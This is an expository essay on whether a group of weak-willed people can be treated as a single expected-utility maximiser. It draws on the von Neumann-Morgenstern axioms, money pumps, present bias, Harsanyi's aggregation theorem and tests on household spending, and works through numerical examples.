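# Whether a society of weak-willed people can be treated as one utility maximiser

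## What it means to treat a group as a utility maximiser

Economists, philosophers and AI theorists often describe a group of people as if it were one person with one set of aims. They speak of what a household wants, how a state weighs growth against defence, or how much humanity cares about its grandchildren. The formal version treats the group as an expected-utility maximiser, meaning an agent that always chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted utility, given one fixed utility function and one set of beliefs. Economists who model a whole economy this way use a representative agent, an imagined maximiser whose choices match the combined choices of everyone in the group.

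If a state can be treated as a utility maximiser, anyone who knows its utility function can predict its response to a new tax or a threat without following millions of citizens. But people put off what they mean to do, give in to things they think they ought to refuse, and change their minds as a reward comes near. A group of such people may have no fixed aim, although their errors may cancel out and institutions may hold them to their plans. Whether the group counts as a utility maximiser depends largely on how its members combine, whether by adding up their utilities, voting, trading, signing contracts, or simply acting side by side. It also depends largely on what the claim means, which is a question for decision theory.

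### Four conditions on preference

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard account in 1944. They started from an agent's preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and asked what those preferences must be like if the agent is to count as maximising expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out their four axioms, which in words are these:

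- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, there is some gamble between A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: an agent who likes B at least as much as A also likes a gamble with some chance of B at least as much as a gamble with the same chance of A, when the two gambles are otherwise alike.

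Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four if and only if some utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. Suppose a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 3/4. The same preferences can be represented by giving Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, in which case Bangkok must have 4.

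The zero and unit of each utility function are arbitrary, so comparing two people's functions does not show which of them would gain more from a trip to Cardiff. This makes it difficult to add the functions together. But the proof does not require the agent to be a person or to calculate anything, so a committee whose preferences met the axioms would qualify. In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the approach to cases where the probabilities are not given, and showed that suitable preferences determine the agent's beliefs as well as its utilities.

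People break the axioms even when temptation plays no part. In a problem due to Maurice Allais, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No utility function fits both preferences, because the first requires 0.34 times the utility of $2,400 to exceed 0.33 times the utility of $2,500 plus 0.01 times the utility of nothing, and the second requires the reverse.

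### The money pump

The usual defence of the axioms is a coherence argument, which is meant to show that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will accept sure losses or pass up sure gains. The best-known form is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together are certain to leave it worse off. Some writers on artificial intelligence base predictions about capable machines on such arguments.

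Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the example of a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. She prefers less sugar when she cannot taste the difference, but she prefers three lumps to one. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one, which is a cycle and violates transitivity. Suppose she starts with a one-lump cup and a trader charges her one unit of money per exchange. She pays a unit to swap one lump for three, another to swap three for two, and another to swap two for one. She then has the cup she started with and three fewer units of money, and the trader can repeat the exchanges.

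This works only if each of her preferences is worth the fee. If she prefers two lumps to three by less than one unit of money, she stops at the second trade. Gustafsson replies that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another must be willing to give up something for it, however little, so the trader need only lower the fee. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, a forum post, disputes this, arguing that payments cannot shrink without limit because a trader who offers a tiny chance of paying a dollar still needs a physical device that can produce that chance. This limit seems to matter in practice for a society of people with faint preferences, because the fainter the preferences in the cycle, the less a trader can extract per round, and at some point the takings no longer cover the trader's own costs.

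A coffee drinker who knows the whole sequence in advance can also protect herself. She foresees that she would accept the last trade, so accepting the second would lead back to her original cup at a loss. She prefers the three lumps she gets from the first exchange, so she stops there. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The trader first asks her to pay one unit to keep her one-lump cup and end the dealing. If she refuses, he will offer her two lumps, and if she refuses that too, three. At the last offer, she would take three lumps over one. Refusing the middle offer would therefore get her three lumps, and she prefers two, so she would accept it. Refusing the first offer would therefore get her two lumps. If the fee is small enough, she prefers one lump less the fee, so she pays to keep the cup she already had.

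Philosophers dispute how much this proves. *Advice for the Steady* (Thoma 2017) argues that an agent with cyclic preferences can avoid a money pump in other ways, such as departing from her preferences at the crucial moment or changing them temporarily. On this view, money pumps give a reason to have acyclic preferences only to agents who want stable dispositions to choose. That condition is awkward here because people whose preferences shift as rewards approach have the least stable dispositions, and it is unclear what it would mean for a group to want stability. Many philosophers also deny that rationality requires complete preferences, and this dispute matters when members of a group make contracts with one another.

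### Weakness of will and its neighbours

The coffee drinker's problem is that her preferences at a single time form a cycle. People in real societies have other problems, and writers often call several of them "weakness of will" without distinguishing them.

Akrasia is acting against one's own judgement of what is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* gives Donald Davidson's 1970 definition, on which a person acts akratically if he intentionally does one thing while believing he could do another and judging that the other would be better, all things considered. J. L. Austin's example is a diner at a college table who takes two portions of an ice-cream dessert when there is one for each guest. He does it calmly, perhaps against his principles, without losing control of himself.

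Socrates denied that anyone acts against their own better judgment. The twentieth-century moral philosopher R. M. Hare agreed, holding that what a person does when free to do otherwise shows what he really judges best. Revealed preference theory, which Paul Samuelson introduced to economics in 1938, is closely related to Hare's view because it treats choosing a thing and preferring it as the same. Ostapiuk (2022), in *Weakness of will. The limitations of revealed preference theory*, objects that the theory excludes weakness of will by assumption rather than on evidence of how people behave.

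Three savers show what the single name covers. Ana buys a coat while thinking, as she pays, that the money ought to go into her pension. That is akrasia. Ben resolves in January to save his March bonus, but when March comes he thinks the coat is the better use of the money and buys it. Ben acts on his judgement of the moment, so he is not akratic. What he lacks is time consistency, which means carrying out later the plan one chose earlier, if one has learned nothing new. Clara would rather save than not, and has never thought otherwise, but the form takes an hour and she never fills it in. Hers is a weakly held preference, too faint to outweigh the cost or temptation of the moment. (Decision theorists also use "weak preference" to mean "at least as good as", which has nothing to do with faintness.)

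The philosopher Richard Holton has argued that ordinary talk of weakness of will is about people like Ben. On his account, a weak-willed person gives up a resolution too readily, and does so because of the very inclination it was meant to defeat. Someone who drops a plan to go running because he has broken his leg is not weak-willed. It is less clear how often people who give up resolutions too readily also act against their best judgement. May and Holton, in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, hold that they typically do. But according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Holton argued in his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* that when someone gives in to temptation, the person's judgement ordinarily changes too, while in addiction it often does not.

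Clara's choices may fit a utility function that values the hour above the pension. Ben's choices fit no fixed ranking of coats and pensions, because his ranking changes between January and March. If Ana buys the coat every time, her choices may satisfy all four axioms and fit a utility function that ranks coats above pensions. So akrasia need not make a person's behaviour incoherent, but the utility function that fits her behaviour doesn't match what she thinks is worth having. A group of steadily akratic people might therefore behave like a maximiser of something that none of its members endorses.

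The judgement is not always the better guide. Several philosophers have discussed the example of Huckleberry Finn, who judges that he ought to hand over his friend Jim, an escaped slave. His judgement leaves out most of what matters, and he fails to act on it.

### Present bias in numbers

Plans like Ben's fail in a regular way, which economists model simply as present bias. People give extra weight to whatever happens now, so they reverse their plans when the time to act comes. Ostapiuk gives the standard example. Most people choose $105 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, but almost everyone chooses $100 today over $105 tomorrow. People who chose the $105 in 31 days switch to the $100 if they can choose again on the thirtieth day.

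Among the economists who built such behaviour into their models, Ostapiuk lists David Laibson (1997) and Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin (1999). The simplest model of this kind is the quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta model. It begins with a discount factor, delta, which is the weight that a person gives to a benefit one period later, relative to the same benefit now. A second number, beta, then marks down everything that is not immediate. If u₀ is today's benefit, u₁ tomorrow's and so on, the value of the whole stream today is

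u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

When beta is 1, the model is ordinary discounting at a constant rate. A person with a beta of 1 and a low delta is impatient but consistent, because each day's delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion, whether the day is tomorrow or a year away. When beta is below 1, delaying a reward from today to tomorrow reduces its value by a larger proportion than any later one-day delay.

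This example uses a beta of 0.6 and a delta of 0.95 per day. The delta is far too low for a real person, since it cuts the value of anything a hundred days away to less than one per cent, but it keeps the arithmetic short.

| When the person chooses | Value of 10, the earlier reward | Value of 15, one day later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, between 10 now and 15 tomorrow | 10 | 0.6 × 0.95 × 15 = 8.55 | 10 |
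| Today, between 10 on day 100 and 15 on day 101 | 0.6 × 0.95¹⁰⁰ × 10 ≈ 0.036 | 0.6 × 0.95¹⁰¹ × 15 ≈ 0.051 | 15 |
| On day 100, between the same two rewards | 10 | 8.55 | 10 |

Well before day 100, beta applies to both rewards and cancels out, so the person compares 10 with 15 less five per cent, or 14.25, and plans to wait for the 15. On day 100 beta applies only to the 15, which is then worth 8.55, so the person takes the 10. In general, the person reverses the plan whenever the earlier reward lies between beta times delta times the later reward and delta times the later reward, here between 8.55 and 14.25. Ostapiuk's dollar amounts produce the same reversal with weaker discounting, such as a beta of 0.9 and a delta of 0.999 per day.

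A trader can exploit the reversal. Suppose the person holds a claim to 10 on day 100. Today the trader offers to swap it for 15 on day 101 for free, and the person accepts. On day 100 the trader offers to reverse the swap for a fee of one unit. The person accepts again, because 9 at once beats the 8.55 that 15 a day later is worth to them, and ends up with 9 instead of the 10 they would have had without trading. A person who foresaw the second trade would refuse the first and keep the 10, but could not get the 15 as long as the second offer stood.

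This differs from the coffee drinker's case because Gustafsson's agents keep the same preferences throughout the series of trades, whereas the present-biased person has one ranking today and another on day 100. Each ranking may be coherent by itself. Thomas Schelling and Jon Elster therefore described such a person as several selves with conflicting preferences, and Schelling asked which of them should be in charge. Ostapiuk answers that it should be the self that forms intentions. Whether or not that is right, treating a present-biased person as one agent raises a small-scale version of the problem of treating a group as one agent.

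### When the claim is empty

We can still describe every one of these cases as utility maximisation if utility may range over whole histories of behaviour, including when and how the agent chose. We give utility 1 to the history in which Ben resolves in January and buys the coat in March, and utility 0 to all others. Ben then maximises utility. The same method works for a riot, a thermostat or a stone. Revealed preference theory comes close to this. If preferring an option just means choosing it, then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, completeness holds automatically, because the agent must choose something.

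Gustafsson observes that any sequence of choices counts as rational unless some rule limits which outcomes count as different. The rule can't simply forbid agents to care about how they came to a choice, because sometimes they reasonably do. In the forum post *Why you must maximize expected utility*, a manager called Alice gives an employee a larger bonus only because she could have recommended him for a better project and did not. The post allows her to care about that, but only as a fact about the world that would matter to her whoever was making the decision. Gustafsson's rule is stricter because it treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. Both proposals need a view about what an agent may sensibly care about, and that view must be based on something other than the agent's choices.

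Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what the person wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns those wants into conduct and contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the conduct. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any conduct and any reward function, some planner would produce that conduct from that reward function.

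A person's conduct does not determine what he wants, because very different accounts fit it. He could be a perfect planner who gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what he does and 0 for anything else. He could want nothing and act the same way whatever the rewards were, or he could hate everything he does and always pick the worst action available. For any sensible account of what Ben wants and how he goes wrong, there is a reversed account that fits just as well, in which he wants the opposite and errs in the opposite direction. Watching him longer does not help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what he would do in every situation. If he asks a friend to lock up his bonus, the reversed account fits that too, because the request is also conduct, even though most people would take it as a sign that he wants to save and does not trust himself.

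Armstrong and Mindermann argued that choosing the simplest account does not reliably pick out the true one. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the account. For any reasonable programming language, they argued, the absurd readings are among the simplest, and the reversed reading is about as simple as the sensible one. This part is less firm than the first theorem because "reasonable" has no precise definition. They concluded that an observer needs assumptions about what people want or how they err that no observation can supply. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational. It is much less clear that they share them about parliaments and markets. A legislature that votes every year to balance the following year's budget may want low debt and be weak-willed, or it may want high spending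 and vote that way to look responsible.

### Three tests

The claim that a group is a utility maximiser must be falsifiable. Three tests make it so, and each needs a separate answer because a group can pass one and fail another.

A group passes the test of fit if one stable utility function over outcomes accounts for its choices. The outcomes must come from a list drawn up before anyone looks at the choices, such as incomes, laws, tonnes of carbon or years of life. "Stable" means that the ranking does not depend on the date of choosing. A group that behaves like the person in the beta-delta example fails, because it ranks 15 on day 101 above 10 on day 100 until day 100 arrives, when it reverses the ranking. Redescribing the 10 as "10 at the moment of choosing" would restore the fit, but it would also make the claim that the group maximises utility empty again.

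A group passes the test of sure loss if nobody could lead it, through steps it accepts, to a position certainly worse than one it could have kept. The exploiter must know nothing that the group doesn't, because losing to a better-informed opponent isn't a sign of incoherence. "Worse" may mean worse by the group's own ranking, but that presupposes that the group has one. The clearest case is a loss that leaves every member worse off. Maximisers with foresight pass this test, and Gustafsson argues that they do so even when facing an endless series of offers. Groups that fail the test of fit may also pass the test of sure loss, because they look ahead, because their preferences are too weak for them to pay a fee to satisfy, or because nobody is in a position to make them the offers.

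A group passes the test of prediction if modelling it as a maximiser predicts its new choices better than a simpler description does. Suppose a utility function reproduces a council's last ten budgets. If the rule "last year's figure plus two per cent" predicts the eleventh just as well, the utility function adds nothing. Trivial utility functions also fail this test. A function that rewards whatever the group does only lists the group's actions in another notation, so it predicts no more than the list does. There is some reason to expect a genuine utility function to do better. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that a reward function is usually a much shorter and more robust description of a task than a full list of what to do in each situation, especially when the task involves planning. But their remark is about machines learning tasks, and it may not hold for a town council.

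## Adding up the members' utilities

The most direct way to turn many agents into one is to add up their utility functions and have the group choose whatever gives the highest total. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, a group that maximises expected utility must do something very close to this. Philosophers mostly discuss his theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, but its conditions also show what members must be like for their utilities to be added up. Adding them up is difficult when members are weak-willed, or even when they merely disagree about the facts.

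### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi made four assumptions:

- Every member ranks lotteries as an expected-utility maximiser would.
- The group does so too.
- The members and the group agree on the probability of each outcome in each lottery.
- The group satisfies the Pareto condition, which requires it to prefer whatever all its members prefer. Harsanyi used a version about indifference: if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

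It follows that there are fixed weights w₁ to wₙ, one for each member, and a constant c, such that the group's utility for any outcome x is

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c.

Requiring the group to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is indifferent still allows some weights to be zero or negative. If the group must also prefer any lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody, every weight can be positive.

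A small example shows why the group has to add its members' utilities. Suppose one outcome gives Ana 2 units of utility and Dan none, a second gives Dan 2 and Ana none, and a third gives them 1 each. A fair coin toss between the first two outcomes gives each of them an expected utility of 1, so both are indifferent between the toss and the third outcome, and the group must be indifferent too. Because the group also maximises expected utility, it values the toss at the average of its utilities for the first two outcomes. Its utility for the even outcome must therefore be halfway between its utilities for the two uneven ones. The forum post *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* uses a similar comparison. The general proof has the same two steps. The indifference condition means that the group's utility can depend only on the list of members' utilities. Because everyone maximises expected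 utility, averaging two such lists must also average the group's utilities, and only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property.

A group that cared only about its worst-off member would break the pattern. It would give 0 to each of the uneven outcomes and 1 to the even one, so it would turn down the toss even though neither Ana nor Dan minded. *A Story of Consistency* (Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos, 2023) shows that this rule is close to adding up. Both rules always select at least one option, treat the members alike, pick a unanimous favourite where there is one, and are stable under small changes in the utilities. They differ in how the members must judge options under uncertainty for the group's choices to stay consistent. Suppose a group would work in the laboratory if it were sunny and also if it rained. If the members judge each place by its expected utility under a shared forecast,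 adding up is the rule that still sends the group to the laboratory before it knows the weather. The worst-off rule does the same if they judge each place by its utility in whichever weather is worse there.

Harsanyi assumed, rather than derived, that the group maximises expected utility, so his theorem gives no reason to think that any actual parliament or family is a maximiser. But it does give a planner a method for passing the test of fit, which is to learn everyone's utility function, fix the weights and always pick the option with the highest weighted sum. The method also tolerates some error, since *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a maximising group with only small violations of the Pareto condition still has a utility function close to a weighted sum.

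The planner has to get the weights from somewhere else. Each member's utility function has an arbitrary unit, so doubling Ana's numbers and halving her weight changes nothing. A commenter on the forum post *How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?* imagines two people who both assign chocolate a utility of 1 and vanilla a utility of 2, and who would climb the same number of stairs to get vanilla. One feels strongly about everything, including stairs, and the other is content whatever happens. The commenter thinks the first should count for more, but a planner would find no reason for this in their behaviour. For a related reason, Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, warns against reading the sum as total well-being, since a utility function that represents choices between lotteries may not measure how well someone's life is going.

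### Which utilities to add

Adding up the members' utilities requires one utility function for each member, but a weak-willed member has two candidates. Ana buys a coat while thinking that the money ought to go into her pension, so she ranks the two options differently in judgement than in choice.

Suppose Ana, Dan and Eva jointly inherit some money, which they can save or spend on a holiday. We can put their utilities on one scale by assigning 0 to losing the money and 10 to a windfall that would pay for both the savings and the holiday. Ana judges saving to be worth 8, so she thinks it exactly as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of the windfall and a 20% chance of losing the money. But her choices give saving a utility of only 4, because she accepts any such gamble instead of saving if the chance of the windfall is above 40%.

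| | Saving, in judgement | Spending, in judgement | Saving, in choice | Spending, in choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Dan | 7 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Eva | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Sum | 19 | 16 | 12 | 19 |

Ana and Dan are akratic: they judge saving to be better but choose to spend. Eva prefers the holiday and acts accordingly. The group should save if the planner adds up judgements, but spend if the planner adds up choices. Both sums are proper utility functions, and Harsanyi's theorem applies to each. Changing the weights would not settle the matter, because all three members choose spending over saving, so a group that satisfies the Pareto condition for choices must spend whatever the weights. If Eva came to share the others' judgement, the Pareto condition for judgements would also require the group to save, and no group could meet both requirements.

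Choices are worth adding up because an outsider can see them, and they usually predict what people will do next better than judgements do. A travel agent who wants to know whether the three will book should use the last two columns. Someone who acts on the members' behalf, such as a trustee, has reason to add up their judgements instead. Ana and Dan would tell a trustee to save, and would think the trustee had failed them by copying their lapses. A similar disagreement comes up in the comments on *How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?*, where one participant sets aside a wish, arguing that people want it only in the moment and probably wouldn't on reflection. But the members' judgement isn't always wiser than their conduct; Huckleberry Finn's, for example, is not. The trustee also has to rely on what the members say about themselves, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that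 conduct alone cannot reveal which purchases were lapses.

A forecaster can therefore treat the three people as maximising one thing, while a trustee treats them as maximising another. What they actually maximise, if anything, depends on when the group acts. They maximise the judgement sum if they set up a standing order on a Sunday when they are thinking clearly, and the choice sum if they decide in the evening with a holiday website open. If the group acts in both ways, neither function will fit its conduct.

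A planner might try adding each member's two functions together first. *How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?* treats this as the normal way a person settles an inner conflict, with the stronger desire winning. The post then gives an exception. Someone who wants to be good, but would also get a thrill from stealing, often discards the second desire instead of weighing it against the first. Ana may therefore have views about whether her taste for coats deserves a small weight or none, and those views may be as unsteady as her other preferences.

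The planner could also decline to pick between a member's judgement and her choice. Ana would then prefer one option to another only when her judgement and her choice agree, which gives her incomplete preferences and a set of two utility functions. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, extends the theorem to members and groups with incomplete preferences. Each function in the group's set is a weighted sum that takes one function from each member. The paper's condition still lets the planner use only the judgement sum, but *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) gives a companion condition under which the planner must use every combination. In the table, some combinations favour saving and others favour spending, so the group would leave the two unranked. It would respect both the judgements and the choices of Ana and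 Dan, but it would no longer maximise one utility function.

Weakly held preferences cause far less difficulty. Clara would rather have a pension than not, but won't spend an hour filling in the form. Suppose she gains 3 units of utility from the pension and loses 4 by spending the hour. If a thousand people are like Clara, and one clerk can enrol them all with a single form in an hour, the total gain is 3,000 and the total loss is about 4. Provided someone is in a position to add up these utilities, the group can therefore have a strong preference for something that none of its members would bother to do alone.

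People like Ben, whose ranking changes as the date approaches, give the planner a different utility function to add on each date. Even patient people may discount the future at different rates.

### When members disagree about the facts

Harsanyi assumes that all members assign the same probabilities to events. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, point out that this is restrictive, since people who all want peace and prosperity still disagree about how to get them. In their example, two gentlemen agree to fight a duel, although either can back out. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win. At exactly 85%, each man's expected utility from the duel is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, so both prefer it to no duel.

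Whoever wins the duel, one man gets a utility of 1 and the other gets −5, for a total of −4. The expected total is therefore −4 whatever probability the group assigns to each man winning, so a group that adds up utilities with equal weights must oppose the duel. But the Pareto condition requires the group to favour the duel, because both members do.

*The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) shows that the conflict is general. It assumes that the group forms its beliefs only from the members' beliefs and its values only from their values, adopts any belief that all the members share, and always makes decisions that satisfy a Pareto requirement. Under those conditions, the group can form its beliefs only by copying one member's. *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1993) uses Savage's framework,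 in which each person has their own probabilities. It shows that when either the members' beliefs or their utilities are sufficiently varied, the indifference version of the Pareto condition leads to a form of dictatorship. With a stronger version of the condition, no coherent group preference exists unless the members have identical beliefs or identical utilities.

Suppose the group's beliefs average the members' beliefs and its utilities average theirs. Multiplying out the group's expected utility then gives some terms that pair one member's probabilities with another's utilities. But the Pareto condition makes the group's expected utility a weighted sum of the members' own expected utilities, in which each member's probabilities appear only with that member's utilities. The mixed terms therefore have to vanish, and when beliefs and utilities vary enough, they vanish only if one member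 has all the weight.

Gilboa and colleagues conclude that the Pareto condition is too strong. The gentlemen agree about the duel only because they disagree both about who will win and about who should, and the two disagreements cancel out. Mongin (2016) called this "spurious unanimity". Dietrich gives a political example in which everyone in a state wants it to leave a union, half because they expect leaving to open the country to the world and want that, and half because they expect it to close the country off and want that. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, add that tastes cannot be wrong, but when two people's beliefs conflict, at least one of them may be mistaken. The holiday-makers' unanimous choice to spend has a similar flaw, since Ana and Dan think the choice is a mistake while making it.

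Gilboa and colleagues weaken the full condition, requiring the group to follow its members' shared indifference only between options whose probabilities they all agree on. They proved that this weaker condition holds exactly when the group's utility function is a linear combination of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a linear combination of theirs. The group can then be a maximiser again, though it will sometimes overrule a unanimous preference. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) criticises the weaker condition because it can still force the group to follow a unanimous preference that every member would drop if they pooled their private information.

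Averaging beliefs raises a more serious problem for whether a group can keep to a plan. Dietrich changed the duel so that the second gentleman does not mind dying and assigns a utility of 0 to losing. There are now three possibilities: the first man is stronger, the second is stronger, or the second has the better weapon. The second man wins in the last two cases. The men may then learn that their weapons are equal.

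| | First is stronger | Second is stronger | Second is better armed | First is stronger, after the news | Second is stronger, after the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Second gentleman | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average of the two | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The averaged utilities are 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does. Before the news, the group values the duel at −0.75 and opposes it. It also plans for the case where the weapons prove equal. Ruling out the third possibility should raise its probabilities for the two men winning from 0.50 and 0.10 to about 0.83 and 0.17, which makes the duel worth about 0.08, so it plans to fight in that case. When the news comes that the weapons are equal, each gentleman updates his beliefs correctly, and the group averages them again to get 0.72 and 0.28. The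 duel is now worth −0.19, so the group abandons its plan to fight even though the condition for it has been met.

Neither gentleman is weak-willed or has made an error in updating. The group's method of combining them produces the reversal by itself. Dietrich notes that such a group cannot carry out stable plans and is open to Dutch books, which are series of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. The group therefore fails the test of sure loss over time, even though it passes the test of fit at any one moment.

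He proposes taking a geometric average of the beliefs. With two members of equal weight, the group multiplies their probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to 1. This works because learning that something is false leaves the ratios between the remaining probabilities unchanged. The first man thinks it 17 times as likely that he is stronger as that his opponent is, and the second thinks the two equally likely. The geometric average of those ratios is about 4 before and after the news, whereas the ordinary average of the beliefs gives a ratio of 5 before and about 2.6 after. Dietrich proved that, given a continuity requirement and a very weak Pareto condition, only groups that add up utilities and average beliefs geometrically both maximise expected utility and update as they should. His Pareto condition applies only when the members agree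 about the probability of everything, which the members of a real society never do. A society can therefore be a fully coherent maximiser, but people have no obvious reason to accept its decisions every time it overrules them.

### Fairness and the cake

Even members who agree about every probability may dislike the result of maximising a weighted sum of their utilities. The AI researcher Richard Ngo imagines Alice and Bob, who each value cake in proportion to how much of it they get. If they merge into an agent that maximises a weighted sum, whoever has the larger weight gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent is indifferent to who gets it, and the slightest inducement would make it take all the cake from one and give it to the other.

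Alice and Bob might prefer tossing a coin for the cake to giving it to either of them outright, but a group with that preference is not an expected-utility maximiser. If the group is indifferent between giving the cake to Alice and giving it to Bob, the independence axiom requires it to be indifferent to any gamble between the two. Scott Garrabrant, another AI researcher, therefore rejects independence. As Ngo describes Garrabrant's view, rational agents should be able to lock in values such as fairness through agreements they made beforehand, or even agreements they would have made. Ngo uses the example to motivate his own theory, in which members agree on a decision procedure instead of a shared utility function.

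Defenders of Harsanyi can answer that the trouble comes from the utility functions. If Alice's utility is proportional to her share, she is indifferent between half the cake for certain and a coin toss for all of it, and few people feel that way about anything they badly need. If each person's utility is instead the square root of their share, half a cake gives each of them about 0.71, for a total of 1.41, whereas giving one person the whole cake gives a total of 1. Maximising the equal-weighted sum then means splitting the cake equally, without any separate value of fairness.

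They can also put fairness into the outcomes. If Alice cares how the cake is allotted, "Bob gets the cake after a fair toss" and "Bob gets the cake because someone said so" are different outcomes, and her utility function can rank them differently. The sum of utilities may then favour the toss and still satisfy all four axioms. This is legitimate only if the list of outcomes includes the toss from the start, as the test of fit requires. If neither Alice nor Bob cares how the cake was allotted, the Pareto condition requires the group to be indifferent too.

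The defenders can add that a group that prefers coin tosses is exploitable. Suppose the coin lands for Alice. The group still ranks a toss above giving her the cake, so it would give up a few crumbs for the right to toss again, and it could repeat this until no cake was left. On Garrabrant's view, the group made an agreement, Bob has had his chance, and the matter is closed. That protects the cake if the group keeps the agreement, but Ngo observes that whoever loses the toss has a strong incentive to break it. I think weakness of will does the most harm here, because the arrangement requires members to stick to their resolution after they lose.

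Ngo's other objection is about information. A planner who knew everyone's utilities could add them up, but members generally have to ask one another, and anyone who exaggerates gets a larger share of the resources. Weak-willed members make this problem worse, since they may answer honestly and then make choices that contradict their answer.

### A test on households

Economists can test whether a real group behaves as if it had one utility function, and they have done so with couples. Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori used surveys of household spending in Canada to compare couples with people living alone. Their main test was whether demand is symmetric. Suppose the price of coffee rises by a penny and the household receives just enough extra income to be no worse off. It may buy a little more tea. If the household maximises a single utility function, a penny rise in the price of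 tea, compensated in the same way, must change its coffee purchases by the same amount. This is because both changes come from one function, the lowest cost of reaching a given level of utility, and the order in which the two prices are varied makes no difference.

This test did not reject symmetry for people living alone, but it did for couples. Couples also failed a test of income pooling, the assumption that a household's spending depends on its total income and not on who brings it in.

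Harsanyi's formula suggests an explanation. A couple that maximised a sum with fixed weights would have one utility function and would pass the test. But if a pay rise gives one partner more say, the weights change, and the couple behaves like a slightly different maximiser after each change in prices or incomes. Browning and Chiappori therefore tested a looser model, which assumes only that the couple's decisions are efficient, meaning that neither partner could do better without the other doing worse. This model allows demand to depart from symmetry only in a restricted way, because two people have only one balance of power between them. The couples' spending was consistent with this model.

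Peet and Thomas (2010) ran tests of this kind on Indonesian households and likewise found that adults living alone fitted the model of a single decision-maker while larger households did not. But they also rejected efficiency for the larger households, which suggests that some families leave everyone worse off than necessary. Comparing these households with single people shows the effect of combining two people only if those who live together are otherwise like those who don't. Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, calls it controversial to assume that singles and couples have the same preferences, and has devised a way to test this assumption.

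The single people's success in the symmetry test is some evidence that a weak-willed person can still fit a utility function, since presumably many of them bought things they thought they shouldn't. Symmetry of demand tests how people respond to prices, and someone who steadily overspends on cake can respond to prices quite consistently. The test provides little evidence about whether people stick to their plans.

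### Humanity as an approximate maximiser

*How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?* proposes that eight billion people may share one utility function at a high enough level of abstraction, even if two people who share a kitchen don't have one. Suppose a pizza-lover hates seafood so much that its mere existence offends him, and a seafood-lover feels the same way about pizza. Their perfect worlds are incompatible, but both would be happy enough in a world where people eat what they find tasty and can avoid what they hate. At the level of "tasty food" they want the same thing. The post hypothesises that at the highest levels most people's preferences converge on something like human flourishing. A counting argument mildly supports this. Abstract descriptions have fewer possible states than detailed ones, which means that many conflicting detailed preferences must turn into the same abstract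 preference.

If that is right, humanity might count as a very noisy maximiser of flourishing throughout its history. Power passes from one group to another, and each group pulls events towards its own tastes. A century of rule by pizza-lovers and a century of rule by seafood-lovers may both increase the supply of tasty food, even if their more specific effects cancel out. The post suggests that this would explain why the world mostly gets better, but concedes that there may be too much noise for the idea to be useful.

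The historical claim is about what people actually did, but the convergence is supposed to hold for what they would want after sorting out their conflicting values, which is closer to judgement than to choice. A society of weak-willed people could agree entirely about flourishing and still pursue something else for centuries. The historical claim therefore needs evidence that conduct follows the shared ideal, and a general impression that things have improved is weak evidence of that.

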